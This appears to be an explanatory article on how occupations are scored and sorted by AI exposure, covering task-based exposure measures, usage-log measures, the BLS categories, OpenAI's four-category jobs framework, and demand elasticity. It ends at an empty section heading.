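# Classifying jobs by AI exposure: roles at risk, reorganised, expanded by falling prices, and largely insulated

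## Occupations, tasks and what exposure to AI measures

Classifying jobs by AI exposure means sorting occupations by how artificial intelligence is likely to affect them over the next few years. AI may replace the worker, change what the worker does, raise employment by making the output cheaper so that people buy more of it, or leave the job largely unchanged. An occupation is a kind of job, such as bookkeeper, while a sector, such as finance, employs people in many occupations.

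Rankings of occupations by how much of their work a machine could do are older than chatbots. Frey and Osborne's 2017 forecast of computerisation is one example. Most rankings measure only that quantity, which economists call exposure. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the fullest attempt to link exposure to outcomes. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) covers 921 US occupations, and OpenAI extended it to the European Union in June 2026, using the EU's own list of occupations and Eurostat employment data. Nearly all these schemes start by listing the tasks that make up each job and making a judgement about AI for each task.

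### From tasks to a score

In the United States the list comes from O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that describes each occupation by its tasks and activities. O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each belonging to one occupation. One entry for gambling cage workers is cashing cheques and processing credit card advances for patrons. A task is "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0; all other tasks are "supplemental". O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. It doesn't give the share of working time each task takes, so that has to be estimated.

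Take an invented occupation, a claims clerk at a small insurer, with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Could AI halve the time? | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to claimants | 40% | Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 | 0.40 |
| Check claims against policy records | 30% | Yes, with extra software that links the AI to the records | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspect damaged goods | 20% | No | 0 | 0 |
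| Sort and store paper originals | 10% | No | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's exposure is the sum of the last column, 0.55, or 55%. This is a weighted average, so it depends on the weights. Suppose a researcher has no time shares and instead counts each core task twice and each supplemental task once. If storing paper is the only supplemental task, the same four judgements give a score of 0.43.

### The half-the-time test

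The scoring in the table follows *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the starting point for most current work. The paper defined a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT), or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Quality counted as the same if whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Annotators labelled each task E0 for no exposure, E1 if the model alone could halve the time, or E2 if that would require additional software.

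These labels produce three scores for each occupation. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. For the claims clerk, the scores are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. The choice of score greatly changes the estimates for the whole economy. Based on the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to language models alone, and up to 49% did when supporting tools and other generative models were included. The figures people usually quote, that 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, use beta.

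Eloundou and colleagues rated some activities themselves, hired annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models to rate the rest, and had GPT-4 rate every task separately. Under beta, the human and GPT-4 ratings agreed 65.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They also applied some labels to "detailed work activities" that several occupations share, which hid differences between jobs. For example, gambling cage workers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but cage workers do it in person and merchants do it entirely on a computer. Barbers were rated as having reasonably high exposure, which the researchers attributed to not weighting tasks by importance.

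Even perfect labels would omit a good deal, including cost. A task gets the same score whether the tool that halves the time it takes is nearly free or requires a large investment. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves a whole wage if that is the last task in the job that needs a person, but it still has to employ the worker if nineteen others remain.

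The score also leaves out adoption, which Eloundou and colleagues did not predict. It considers quality only by requiring that AI save time without making the work worse. A diagnostic task would score zero if AI made it more accurate but no faster, and the score doesn't measure how often the tool fails. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, weighted task coverage by how often Claude succeeded and how much each task mattered to the job. This changed its estimate of which jobs were exposed.

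Exposure measures leave out demand, which is their largest omission for anyone interested in employment. The half-the-time test concerns the hours a task takes, but the number of people an occupation employs also depends on how much of the finished product buyers want. Eloundou and colleagues state that exposure does not separate effects that help workers from effects that displace them. Readers often miss this, and Imas observes that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put a ranking of occupations online as a weekend project, it spread as a forecast of job losses, although the scores were a quick AI-generated estimate of how digital each job was.

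Averaging task scores assumes that the tasks are separable, so that automating the clerk's letters doesn't change the value of the clerk's inspections. Imas thinks this assumption is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a breakdown into tasks misdescribed how people do most of the work in an occupation.

### Theoretical and observed exposure

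The half-the-time test gives theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's task time that AI could substantially speed up or perform. Observed exposure is the share of task time for which AI use appears in usage data. Companies that run chatbots have access to the conversations, so they can estimate observed exposure by classifying what each conversation is about, usually without knowing the user's occupation.

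In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude from December 2024 and January 2025. They arranged nearly 20,000 task statements in a tree and had Claude work down from broad groups to the single statement that best fitted each conversation. A task counted as in use if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. By that standard, about 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three-quarters. The team classed 43% of conversations as automation, where the user hands over the task with little further involvement, and 57% as augmentation, where the user learns something, checks work or refines a draft with the AI. The method cannot distinguish work from personal use, so a dietitian planning a client's meals and a person planning dinner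 may look the same. It also does not show what users did with the text afterwards.

Microsoft's researchers took a different route with Copilot, the company's chatbot. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, matched conversations from January to September 2024 to O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which apply across occupations, and allowed several matches per conversation. They kept the user's goal apart from the AI's action. Someone who asks how to fix a printer has a repair as the goal, while the AI is explaining. For each activity in an occupation they then multiplied four numbers:

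- 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of usage, otherwise 0
- the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task
- the share in which it covered at least a moderate part of the activity
- the weight of the activity in the occupation

An activity with a weight of 0.2 that passes the usage threshold, with 80% completion and moderate coverage in half the conversations, adds 0.08 to the score. The sum over all activities is the occupation's "applicability score", which the team calculated separately for goals and actions and then averaged. The classification is noisy. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the AI classifier and human annotators was about 0.40, and agreement between two humans was only about 0.51. Still, the scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, which is reassuring because the two measures use such different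 raw data. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applies the scheme to the workplace version of Copilot, where the average conversation contained 1.68 activities on the user's side and 3.26 on the AI's.

Richmond's ChatGPT measure covers work-related consumer conversations from the second half of 2025. It compares a task's share of those conversations with the share expected from the labour time it takes up in the US economy. A task that appears at the expected rate counts as fully realised, one that appears at half the rate counts as half realised, and anything above the expected rate gets no extra credit. A fully realised task is therefore at least as prominent in ChatGPT traffic as in the working week, but this does not mean that everyone who does it uses AI for it. If all users sent twice as many messages in the same proportions, a fresh calculation would give the same score, so Richmond plans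 to index later releases to the first one to make growth visible.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory use the Claude logs to measure observed exposure. They count a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentation half. For the claims clerk, suppose the logs contain plenty of letter-writing, all of it clerks refining drafts with the AI, and no checking of claims. Anthropic's method would put the clerk's observed exposure at 20%, while OpenAI's, which doesn't adjust for how the AI is used, would put it at 40%.

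Both companies find a wide gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. In computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. About 30% of workers had no observed exposure. Only 3% of Claude use fell on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as out of reach, so the theoretical ratings are rarely too strict. The gap comes from feasible tasks that do not appear in the usage data. For example, authorising drug refills has the highest possible rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. They suggest that the reasons include legal constraints, specialised software, the need for human checking and the limits of the models.

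Part of the gap is probably an artefact, because each company sees only the use of its own product. Anthropic (2026) began surveying users in April and reported in June that respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed measure for their occupation implied. Surveys of workers do not depend on one company's logs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) presents two indexes built from survey data, which suggest that use is widespread but shallow.

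Usage data is also limited in how well it can tell occupations apart. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported on a study of ChatGPT messages in which recording information and making decisions were top uses in nearly every occupation. Even educators used ChatGPT more for recording information than for teaching. A measure based on such broad activities will tend to make office jobs look more alike than they are.

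### The BLS exposure categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes official employment figures and projections, released its own classification. It combines five outside sources, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three are theoretical: the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, a version by Eisfeldt and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 applied the same half-the-time test, and an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other two, the Claude measure of Massenkoff and McCrory and the Copilot measure of Tomlinson and colleagues, are based on observed use. The five sources are not fully independent. Three depend on the half-the-time test, because the Claude measure also uses ratings from that test as a filter.

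BLS replaced every score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower in the same source. It then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the average of the two observed ones. Using these two figures, BLS grouped 831 occupations into four levels (low, moderate, high and very high) with a clustering algorithm. Where a source did not cover an occupation, BLS predicted the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's major group, which it did for 211 of 4,155 values. TechInformed reports 206 occupations at the very high level, about a quarter of the total.

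The levels are purely relative because the method uses ranks. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, none of them would change level. The theoretical sources are also old, and assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. Richmond notes that AI can now, in some formats, do two of the software developer's tasks with low theoretical exposure, training users and meeting with management.

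BLS states that the categories "do not distinguish between AI impacts from automation versus augmentation". One of its inputs, the Claude measure, gives automated use more weight, but that information can't be recovered from the final level because it has passed through a ranking and a median. The bureau also warns that a level does not forecast employment, wages or adoption. Its separate employment projections, described in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, show why the warning is needed. Customer service representatives and web developers are both at the very high level, but TechInformed reports that BLS expects employment to fall by 5% among the representatives and grow by nearly 4% among the developers by 2035.

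### Four levels and four outcomes

Exposure levels, from low to very high, rank occupations on a single scale. Insulated occupations are at the low end of this scale, while at-risk, reorganised and expanded occupations are all at the high end, so measuring exposure more finely would not separate those three. Separating them requires knowing whether a person must still deliver the service for legal, relational or physical reasons (human necessity) and how buyers respond when the price falls. OpenAI's sorting rule adds these two considerations to exposure.

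Imas illustrates how demand affects employment with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. The workers become ten times as productive and the price drops. Exposure is the same however many calculators buyers then want, but the firm needs one worker if they want no more than before and twenty if they want twenty times as many.

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If a 10% price cut raises the quantity by 15%, the elasticity is 1.5, which economists often write as −1.5.

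Data entry keyers are an example of the at-risk category, which OpenAI calls "higher automation risk". Their main task is to read documents and type in the contents. Claude's logs already show substantial automation of this task, and little about the work requires a person.

Lawyers can serve as an example of the reorganised category. The law holds a person accountable for representing a client, so the occupation remains. But Richmond points out that employment of lawyers can still fall if each one can handle much more work and lower prices bring in few extra clients.

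Software developers may belong in the expanded category. AI can do much of their work, and demand for their output is among the most responsive to price in Richmond's estimates, so cheaper software could lead to more jobs for developers.

Dishwashers fit the insulated category, which OpenAI calls "less immediate change". Their work is physical, and their tasks appear too rarely in Claude's logs to be counted.

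## How occupations are sorted into four categories

OpenAI's framework sorts occupations using a short series of tests of AI exposure, demand response to falling prices, and human necessity. Richmond's April report on the United States shows the tests as a flowchart. *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) gives numerical cutoffs, so anyone with an occupation's scores can work out its category. The scores are harder to get because, apart from exposure, they are largely estimates from OpenAI's own language models.

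### Theoretical exposure

Richmond's exposure score starts from the task labels of Eloundou and colleagues. Like their zeta score, it gives full weight to tasks that need extra software, so the claims clerk from the earlier example scores 70%.

Giving full weight to tasks that need extra software is a convention. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a paper that builds an open exposure index, describes this weight as "not an empirical quantity". No measurement could show that a weight of 1 is right and 0.5 is wrong. The choice still matters when the cutoff is fixed, since the clerk scores only 40% if such tasks get a weight of zero.

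The labels also date from 2023. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the same classes but redefines each one for 2026 agents, which can carry out multi-step work. Richmond's two reports use the 2023 labels, so some occupations may score low only because nobody has re-rated them. The list of inputs had not changed by November 2026, when Richmond presented the framework in a World Bank talk (2026).

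Europe has no equivalent of the O*NET task ratings, so Richmond applies the US scores to Europe using an official table that links American occupations to European ones. An exact match gets a weight of 1.00, a narrow match 0.90, a close match 0.80 and a broad match 0.70. Nearly half of the 4,210 links are broad. Suppose a European occupation has an exact match with an exposure of 60% and a broad match with 38%. The weighted average is 51%, just over the European cutoff of 50%, while a simple average would be 49%.

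### Human necessity

Richmond distinguishes three types of human necessity:

- **Regulatory or accountability necessity** applies when a licensed person must make or approve decisions, or when someone has to take responsibility for the result. Court reporters are near the top of some exposure rankings, but in most jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript.
- **Relational necessity** applies when much of a service's worth lies in the relationship with the person who provides it, as in teaching or crisis social work.
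- **Physical necessity** applies when the job requires action in the physical world, such as bedside care, field inspection or plumbing.

Many jobs fit more than one description, but Richmond gives each occupation a single label. Physical necessity takes priority, followed by regulatory and then relational necessity. For example, Richmond labels midwives "physical", although they also carry professional responsibility and have close relationships with patients.

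This order affects the statistics on why people remain necessary, but not an occupation's final category, which depends only on whether necessity is high or low. Of the 2,609 European occupation titles that Richmond examined, 49% are labelled physical, 28% regulatory or accountability-based, and 9% relational. The other 14% fit none of the three. Because the relational label comes last, the 9% excludes relational jobs that are also physical or regulated, so it understates how much work depends on relationships.

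Neither report specifies how strong a necessity must be to count as high. In the worked cases below, the residual group counts as low and everything else as high, which fits the examples in the EU report.

The framework defines human necessity strictly, so customers' preference for dealing with a person does not count towards it. This mainly affects customer service. Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of a virtual customer service representative, though many people still prefer to talk to a human. The framework therefore treats these workers' jobs as having no human necessity.

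It may not be possible to separate preference from relational necessity. Richmond says that relational necessity is "largely based on what people prefer today". A parent who wants a human teacher and a bank customer who wants a human on the phone both have a preference, but the framework counts only the parent's. This may be justified, because teaching a child without a relationship is arguably a different service, whereas a corrected bank statement is the same whoever corrects it. If the customer's preference also counted, customer service representatives would move from at risk to reorganised.

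### Price elasticity and the net employment effect

To estimate elasticity, Richmond gave a GPT-5.4 model a profile of each occupation, built from its O*NET title, description, tasks and work activities. Richmond asked the model to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice or restaurant meals, and then estimate how much more of that output people, firms and governments would want over the next two to three years if its price fell by 10% and its quality stayed the same.

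The model was instructed to consider only demand for the output, and to ignore AI exposure and demand for workers. Its estimate was meant to be higher where a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent use or more customisation. It was meant to be closer to zero where something other than price fixes the quantity, such as the number of emergencies (as in firefighting), legal mandates, public budgets or insurance reimbursement.

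Graphic designers and software developers have some of the highest US estimates. The estimates are 0.7 for childcare workers, 0.8 for home health aides and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. In the EU, Richmond puts the median occupation at about 0.7.

Richmond considers the US figures largely consistent with published research, but at least one estimate the report cites, an elasticity of 0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, is well above the model's range. Richmond calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework and describes the values as proxies. *Who Counts as Exposed?* warns that, without outside evidence, a language model rating a task's exposure relies largely on its existing associations between the task and AI. The same could easily be true of a model estimating how many more people would hire an interior designer if prices fell.

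An occupation's category depends on the net employment effect of a 10% increase in productivity on its AI-exposed tasks, not on the elasticity. For the EU, Richmond obtained this effect from a separate round of model estimates. The direct effect is the change in labour needed to produce the same output. The scale effect is the extra labour needed because lower prices, faster delivery, better quality or new uses raise the amount sold. The net effect is the sum of the two, so a direct effect of −3% and a scale effect of +2% give a net effect of −1%.

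Nobody observed how much of the cost saving would reach buyers, so the model's output includes an unstated assumption about this pass-through. An occupation's elasticity alone is enough to guess whether the net effect is positive or negative, but not to calculate the effect.

### The decision rule

The EU report's rule has five steps, and an occupation stops at the first one that applies:

1. If exposure is below 50%, the occupation is insulated.
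2. If the net employment effect is above zero, it is expanded.
3. If human necessity is high, it is reorganised.
4. If the net effect is at least −0.5% but below zero, it is reorganised.
5. Otherwise it is at risk.

Step 4 is a tolerance band for low-necessity occupations with small declines. Richmond regards these declines as ambiguous and gives the occupations the milder label. The text accompanying the report's chart includes the band, but the appendix on classification omits it, so a reader who followed the appendix alone would classify these occupations as at risk.

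Taken literally, the band makes a low-necessity occupation with a net effect of −0.3% reorganised but one with exactly 0% at risk, because zero is neither positive nor inside the band. This is probably a wording mistake, but it could affect real cases, since a model that outputs round numbers can easily produce direct and scale effects that cancel out. The band also excludes small increases, so an occupation with a net effect of +0.1% is expanded, although an increase that small is as ambiguous as a decrease of the same size.

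On the US report's chart, Richmond draws the exposure line at a different point, where strongly AI-applicable tasks take up roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week, or 37.5%. Richmond does not use this figure for Europe because the data on how Europeans divide their working time are less complete and because 15 hours is a larger share of a shorter week.

The shorter week explains only part of the difference, since 15 hours is 43% of a 35-hour week. Richmond chose 50% because it best preserved the US division between low and higher exposure after the scores were converted using the table of linked occupations. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. The US chart shows "strongly AI-applicable" time, while the European cutoff applies to total theoretical exposure, which sounds broader and would fit a higher cutoff.

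### Four occupations run through the rule

Richmond gives labels for a few European occupations but not their scores, so for real jobs it is necessary to reason partly backwards.

A **customer service representative** has no human necessity under the strict definition, and demand is "unit elastic" (an elasticity of about 1). Richmond classifies the job as under greater automation pressure, or at risk. The rule gives this result only if exposure is at least 50% and the net effect is either below −0.5% or exactly zero. With unit-elastic demand, the loss should be small if customers receive the whole saving. Presumably, either the model estimated that they would receive only part of it, or the result comes from the rule's odd treatment of a zero net effect.

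A **travel agent's** work also has no human necessity, but demand for it is elastic, and Richmond expects lower prices to expand that demand. The rule therefore classifies the job as expanded at step 2, before reaching the test for human necessity.

Because of the order of the steps, the expanded category includes some jobs that are safe only while AI remains a partial substitute. The net effect for travel agents describes a modest gain in productivity, with agents still doing the job. If AI could arrange the whole trip, extra bookings would not require extra agents, however elastic the demand. Richmond accepts that AI could at some point cut costs so far that automation outweighs the growth in demand, and treats this as a potentially critical part of the long-run effects.

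For a **nurse responsible for general care**, necessity is physical and demand is inelastic, because a lower price creates few extra patients. Richmond concludes that human delivery remains central, which fits both the reorganised and insulated categories. If the nurse's exposure is 50% or more, the occupation is reorganised, because the net effect is very likely negative and necessity is high. If exposure is below 50%, it is insulated.

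The US sources suggest different categories for nursing. Richmond cites nurses, teachers and accountants as examples of AI-exposed work that may remain human-led, which suggests that nursing will be reorganised. *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, Kollmeyer's MarketWatch article on the US report, lists healthcare among the fields with less immediate change, which suggests that nursing is largely insulated.

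The **claims clerk** can serve as a constructed borderline case. Suppose that exposure is 70%, that the direct effect is −3.0% and the scale effect +2.7%, and that the model sees no strong need for a person. The net effect is −0.3%, so the clerk is reorganised, but only because of the band. Small changes to the inputs lead to every other category:

| Change to the clerk's inputs | Exposure | Net effect | Human necessity | Category |
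|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | −0.3% | Low | Reorganised |
| Scale effect is +2.4% | 70% | −0.6% | Low | At risk |
| Scale effect is +3.1% | 70% | +0.1% | Low | Expanded |
| Scale effect is +2.4%, and inspecting damaged goods counts as physical necessity | 70% | −0.6% | High | Reorganised |
| Only tasks that a chatbot can speed up alone count as exposed | 40% | −0.3% | Low | Insulated |

A difference of 0.7 percentage points in the scale effect separates "at risk" from "expanded". A language model or an economist probably couldn't estimate the scale effect for insurance clerks that precisely. Most occupations won't be this close to a boundary, but the category label alone doesn't show which ones are.

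### Shares of employment in the US and the EU

Richmond's headline results are shares of employment, so an occupation with a million workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten thousand.

| Category | OpenAI's name for it in the US report | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | Higher automation risk | 18% | 14% |
| Reorganised | Will reorganize | 24% | 27% |
| Expanded | Grow with AI | 12% | 12% |
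| Insulated | Less immediate change | 46% | 47% |

On both continents more than half of employment is in exposed occupations, and most of those jobs are in the reorganised or expanded categories.

The European shares require an extra estimate because the Eurostat figures that Richmond used count workers in broad occupational groups, not in each of the 2,609 detailed occupations. Richmond divided each group's workers among its occupations using the pattern of US employment. As a check, Richmond replaced most of this pattern with detailed figures from Finland, and no category's share of Finnish employment changed by more than 0.85 percentage points. This supports the division of workers, at least for Finland, but doesn't test the categories themselves. Richmond left another 136 occupations unclassified because they have no exposure score.

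Richmond attributes the smaller at-risk share in Europe to the mix of jobs. Europe has relatively more people in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, while the US has more in management, sales and business services that can be delivered online. This is plausible, but Richmond also re-estimated necessity and elasticity for Europe and may have treated ambiguous cases differently. The US report defines the at-risk category as including weak-necessity jobs whose demand offset is "insufficient or ambiguous", whereas the EU rule moves some ambiguous cases to the reorganised category. If the US classification did not also move such cases, part of the four-point gap comes from the difference in rules.

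Richmond says that "these categories are not job-loss forecasts", and OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026) repeats the caveat for the EU. The 18% counts everyone who works in an at-risk occupation, including those who would keep their jobs. If every at-risk occupation shrank by 2%, the loss would be 0.36% of US employment. Kollmeyer's article nevertheless describes the 18% as jobs at higher risk "of being eliminated". The net effect is an estimate of what a 10% productivity gain would do, and does not predict whether or when employers will achieve one.

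### Where OpenAI's documents disagree

The most conspicuous disagreement is over software developers. The US report puts them in the expanded category, and the first press account, Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*, uses them as its example of that group. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, explained the reasoning to Axios by saying that people once assumed the amount of code was fixed, but more people may want it and pay for it when it is easier to produce. However, OpenAI's own web summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), puts developers in the reorganised category with lawyers and accountants.

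The summary calls its reorganised occupations "plausible examples", so they may have been picked by judgement rather than taken from the results. It also lists the questions in a different order, with the need for a person before the response of demand. Someone who sorted occupations in that order could easily stop at "a person is still central" and put developers in the reorganised group. The report is the better guide to the framework's output.

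Teachers are also classified inconsistently. The web summary puts them in the reorganised group, while Axios gives them as an example of the insulated group and Kollmeyer lists education there. The summary also cites customers' wish for human interaction as a reason people may remain essential, but the report deliberately excludes this factor.

The US report has two versions of several other details:

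| Detail | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs covered | 153.7 million | 147.9 million |
| Reorganised share | 24% | 25% |
| Model used for elasticity | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Method for coding necessity | Asking GPT-5.4 to categorise each occupation | Applying structured rules to titles and descriptions |
| Nurses' necessity | Relational | Physical and accountability |
| Exposure line on the chart | About 15 hours of a 40-hour week | "Half-week cutoff" |
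| Meaning of insulated | Low exposure | No single outcome clearly dominates |

The web summary gives two more job totals, about 148 million in the text and 152 million in its flowchart. Some of these differences hardly matter. An 18% share is 27.7 million jobs using the highest total and 26.6 million using the lowest, and the extra point in the reorganised share may be due to rounding.

The apparent conflict between the two accounts of how necessity was coded matters more to anyone who wants to repeat the work. The accounts may be compatible if GPT-5.4 applied the rules, but Richmond doesn't say that it did. These details matter for jobs such as nursing. Under the priority order, a job that needs bedside care should be physical, and the EU report labels nurses that way. Richmond also writes that teachers must be physically present in the classroom, but labels them relational.

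The two meanings of "insulated" would produce different lists, because a highly exposed occupation with conflicting signals could be included if the category means that no outcome clearly dominates, but not if it means low exposure. The EU report has the same ambiguity. Its introduction attributes the 47% partly to regulation and the need for human presence, but under its decision rule only low exposure makes an occupation insulated.

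The US report and the web summary also differ on the most widely repeated finding about usage. The US report says that ChatGPT use is about three times as high in at-risk jobs as in jobs under less immediate pressure, while the web summary makes the comparison with the workforce as a whole. According to Richmond's averages, observed exposure is 23.8% in at-risk occupations and 6.4% in insulated ones, a ratio of 3.7. The average across all four categories, weighted by employment, is about 13.5%, so exposure in at-risk occupations is only 1.8 times the workforce average. The threefold figure may come from a different measure of use, but on these figures the web summary's version is much too high.

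### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI published the results and sells the technology whose effects the framework describes. Three of the four people who wrote the 2023 exposure paper were affiliated with the company. The usage data come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models estimated elasticity and, according to at least one account, human necessity.

It isn't clear which way OpenAI's commercial interest would push the results. A company that sells AI to employers may want its products to look powerful, but it may also want the disruption to look manageable if it faces regulation. The framework's finding that many highly exposed jobs will change or grow suits both purposes, though that doesn't make it wrong. In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the economics team describes itself as "a small team within an AI lab" that cannot be the sole source of truth. The economist Michael Strain, who calls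 the paper insightful in National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, discloses there that he has been working with OpenAI.

Outsiders could set aside the question of motive if they could rerun the estimates. Richmond calls the European results a "reproducible" benchmark and says reproducing them requires the exact prompts, model version and run records. The two reports describe the prompts but do not print them. Other researchers can still ask a different company's model the same questions about elasticity and necessity, apply the five steps and see how many occupations change category.

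## Roles expanded by falling prices

An occupation belongs in the expanded category when lower prices for its output raise demand so much that employers need more staff, even though each worker produces more. The required response of demand to price can be calculated, and it is usually stronger than under the rule of thumb common in discussions of AI and jobs.

### The break-even elasticity

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a fraction d. What happens to employment then depends on labour's share of the cost of a unit (θ), on pass-through (ρ), which is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price, and on the price elasticity of demand (η). The effect builds up in four steps:

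1. Each unit takes less labour, so if sales did not change, employment would fall by d.
2. The cost of a unit falls by θd, because labour is only part of the cost.
3. The price falls by ρθd, because sellers may keep some of the saving.
4. Buyers purchase about ηρθd more.

Adding the direct effect in step 1 to the scale effect in step 4 gives:

change in employment ≈ d(ηρθ − 1)

Employment grows only if η is greater than the break-even elasticity, 1/(ρθ). The size of the productivity gain, d, doesn't appear in that formula, so for modest changes it determines how far employment moves but not whether it rises or falls. Where demand is elastic enough, faster technical progress therefore means faster job growth. Bessen (2019) makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, against the common view that rapid change is more likely to destroy jobs.

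Imas, for example, gives the simpler, popular rule that an elasticity above one leads to more hiring and an elasticity below one to displacement. This is correct only if ρ and θ are both 1, so that labour is the whole cost and buyers receive the whole saving. Bessen makes both assumptions explicitly, setting the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, as in a competitive market with no other costs. In most businesses labour is only part of the cost, so the break-even elasticity is higher. If labour makes up 60% of the cost, the break-even elasticity is 1.67 when sellers pass on the whole saving and 3.33 when they pass on half.

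The formula is an approximation for small changes. For a 20% fall in labour per unit, an exact calculation is better, assuming the elasticity stays constant as the price falls. If the elasticity is 1.5, labour is the only cost and pass-through is full, the price falls to 0.8 times its old level and sales rise by a factor of 1.40. Each unit takes 0.8 times as much labour as before, so employment rises to 1.12 times its old level (0.8 × 1.40).

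| Elasticity | Labour share of cost | Pass-through | Cost of the AI, as a share of old unit cost | Fall in price | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% | +12% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 12% | −3% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 20% | −6.5% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 15% | +2% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 10% | −6% |

In the second row, demand is elastic by the usual definition, but the occupation still shrinks. The fourth row adds the price of the AI. An employer who saves 20% on labour but spends a quarter of that saving on AI can pass on only a 15% cost reduction, and nearly all of the employment gain disappears.

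The last row illustrates market power, which lets a firm with few competitors keep much of a saving as profit. In the standard textbook case, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of the saving. Such a firm also charges more than its costs, so θ in the formula must be labour's share of the price, which is smaller than its share of the cost. Where a government or insurer fixes the price, pass-through may be zero until it revises the fee.

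The effect on jobs also depends on which product the elasticity refers to. Suppose a designer's pay makes up 5% of the price of a toy. Faster design work barely changes what the toy costs, so the elasticity of demand for toys would have to be 20 before toy sales alone could save the designer's job. But the toy maker might also order three designs for each toy instead of one. Richmond's elasticities refer to the occupation's own output, such as design, so they include this second response, whereas an elasticity of demand for toys would not.

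### Cheaper, better or more wanted

Employment in an exposed occupation can also grow without a fall in price. If the monthly price of an accounting program drops from $50 to $40 and more small businesses subscribe, economists call this a movement along the demand curve. If more subscribe at $50 because a new tax law requires digital records, the curve has shifted. If the price stays at $50 but the program now handles payroll as well, the product has improved.

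The formula directly fits only movement along the curve. A shift in the curve may have nothing to do with AI, in which case the extra jobs would have appeared anyway. Quality improvements are harder to classify. Statisticians often treat them as price cuts because customers get more for the same money, so measured "real" output rises even though nobody pays less. Better quality can create jobs just as a lower price can, but providing it may take labour, which offsets part of step 1.

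OpenAI's category combines jobs that grow because of lower prices with jobs that grow because of faster delivery or better quality, since it is based on the net employment effect, which includes all three. If price cuts were the only effect counted and firms passed on no more than 100% of their cost savings, no occupation with a demand elasticity below one could be in the category.

### The Jevons paradox and its limits

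The Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, yet coal consumption rose sharply because so many new uses became worthwhile. The same could happen with labour. If each legal memo takes a lawyer fewer hours, clients may order so many more memos that total hours rise.

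The paradox occurs when demand is above the break-even, but no general law guarantees that it will be. Fortune (2026) asks whether cheaper legal memos, financial models and consulting decks would meet dormant demand, or whether most of that demand was already being met. For some jobs the answer is fairly clear. Michael Strain points out in National Review that cheaper output will do little to increase the employment of chief executives, since each company needs only one.

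An occupation can also shrink while its industry grows. Fortune notes that accounting software sharply reduced bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry expanded. The Jevons effect may well have raised demand for accounting, but the extra demand went to other workers.

The coal analogy fails completely if AI can do the whole job, as in the earlier example of the travel agent, because more efficient engines still burned coal. Bessen argues that automation of whole jobs has been rare. Of 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had declined by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. This record covers machines that took over parts of jobs, so it is weaker evidence about AI that can take over most of a job.

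### Cloth, steel and cars

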